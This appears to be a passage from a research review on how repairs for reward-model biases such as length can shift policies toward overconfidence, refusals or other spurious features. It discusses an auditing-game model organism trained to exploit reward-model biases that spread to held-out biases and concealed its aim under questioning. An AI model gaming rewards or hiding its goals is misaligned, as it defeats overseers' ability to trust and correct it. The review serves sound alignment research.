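| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

For TriviaQA, the policy had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. The fourth row is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the policy's confidence was uninformative.

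Judged only by length and multiple-choice accuracy, the penalty looked successful. Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is less certain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the heaviest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The proposed explanation is that hedges make answers longer. Reward models often give hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty adds to an existing incentive to sound sure. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell. Under the heaviest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, but only 0.04 of that came from higher confidence, and the rest came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence in the trained policy's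 responses, or measure whether the policy refused more questions.

The penalty was also a fixed amount, not fitted to the reward model's actual preference for length, so it may have been much larger than the bias it was supposed to correct. The results therefore show clearly that a repair can achieve its aim and still make the policy worse, but they leave some doubt about whether substitution or overcorrection was mainly responsible.

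### Published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two repairs for length bias on five reward models. Fein and colleagues' projection removes a direction from the reward model's internal state. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the best.

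On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool all the prompts, so they partly reflect differences between prompts, whereas selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The smallest Skywork model went from mildly favouring long answers (+0.09) to clearly favouring short ones (−0.23).

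A judge then used a method that adjusts for length to compare the selected answers with those the unrepaired reward models had picked. The calibration gave slightly better answers for two reward models, slightly worse ones for two, and no clear change for the fifth. Every result was within two percentage points of an even split. On the GSM8K maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

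The projection did better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improving the selected answers for four of them. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the repaired model's choices won only 46.2% of the comparisons. These are modest effects from a single round of selection, but the pooled figure of 0.037 did not show which reward models would end up worse.

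The wider literature leaves the same question open. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on repairing biased rewards and found the following:

- In five works, the policy's quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve works report better policies but do not measure enough other spurious features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen do not measure how the repair itself changed the policy's quality.

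None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment. The repairs may still have worked. Crome is in the group of twelve, and its gains may well be genuine.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighting of training pairs shows how an average can hide a change of this sort. Accuracy on the Easy pairs of RM-Bench fell by 14 points on average, but it fell by 44 points on those in which the right response to a safety prompt is to answer it. They traced the 44-point fall to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The new weights gave those pairs less influence, so the reward model may have replaced a preference for elaborate answers with one for refusals, though nobody trained a policy on it to find out.

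### Features that are not on the list

Even the recommended evidence covers only the features that somebody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result supports only "no substitution within the measured panel". A panel designed in 2025, for example, would almost certainly have left out goblins, because hardly anyone would have thought to include them. An automatic search for reward-model biases can suggest other features to include, but it finds features that raise scores on its own prompts. Developers would still need to count how often those features appear in the trained policy's responses.

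The method has two other gaps. It compares averages, so it misses a policy that becomes overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history. It also ignores any increase in a feature that counts as relevant. Length often counts as relevant because it is partly informative, so the method might not flag a repair for confidence that led to pointlessly long answers.

Features that seem separate can be linked, which makes it hard to know what belongs on the list. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's conduct were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement with the user. The sycophancy measures did not change significantly in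 the length experiment, so the link doesn't always have this effect.

A policy might also exploit a bias that it was never rewarded for exploiting. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a test model that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained on documents about 52 reward-model biases and then rewarded for exploiting most of them. The model also began to exploit the held-out biases more, and after further training it almost never revealed its aim when questioned. Because the researchers produced this behaviour deliberately, the model shows that such a policy is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one.

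### Value models

A value model learns to predict the reward, so it also learns the reward's dependence on irrelevant features. Suppose the reward is $r = q + b\phi$, where $\phi$ is 1 if the finished response contains a list and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the bonus for a list, and $q$ is everything else. For an unfinished response $s$, an accurate value model predicts

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[q \mid s] + b\,\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid s].$$

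Suppose the bonus for a list is 0.4 points, and the policy goes on to write a list in 90% of answers that begin "There are several options" and 20% of those that begin "The simplest option is". If $q$ is the same on average for both openings, the value model's prediction is 0.28 points higher for the first one before either answer contains a list. PPO reinforces steps that raise the predicted reward, so the policy learns the opening along with the list. A tester who edited only the lists would miss this. GRPO has no value model, so the problem doesn't arise there.

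The 0.28 points are a correct forecast of a faulty reward. A value model can be wrong itself if developers repair the reward but keep the old value model, which will predict the bonus until further training corrects it. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model from a reward model, and a value model started this way might keep some of the reward model's biases. This is a conjecture by analogy with *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which found such inheritance in reward models.

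The closest evidence comes from direct preference optimisation. A policy trained this way has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which sums over tokens and so can score unfinished text. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and others in which this reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the policy's own responses. Adding a length penalty to training made the responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings. An audit on the preference data alone would have missed most of this dependence.

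As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a counterfactual audit of a value model, although research on value functions for training language models continues, for example in *Le Critique* (2026). For such an audit, the tester would take pairs of unfinished responses, have the policy finish each one many times, and average the rewards. The averages are needed because a value model can be right to predict different rewards for two equally good beginnings. If the averages match but the value model's predictions differ, the error is in the value model. If the averages differ as predicted, the tester has to examine the reward and how the policy tends to finish the responses.
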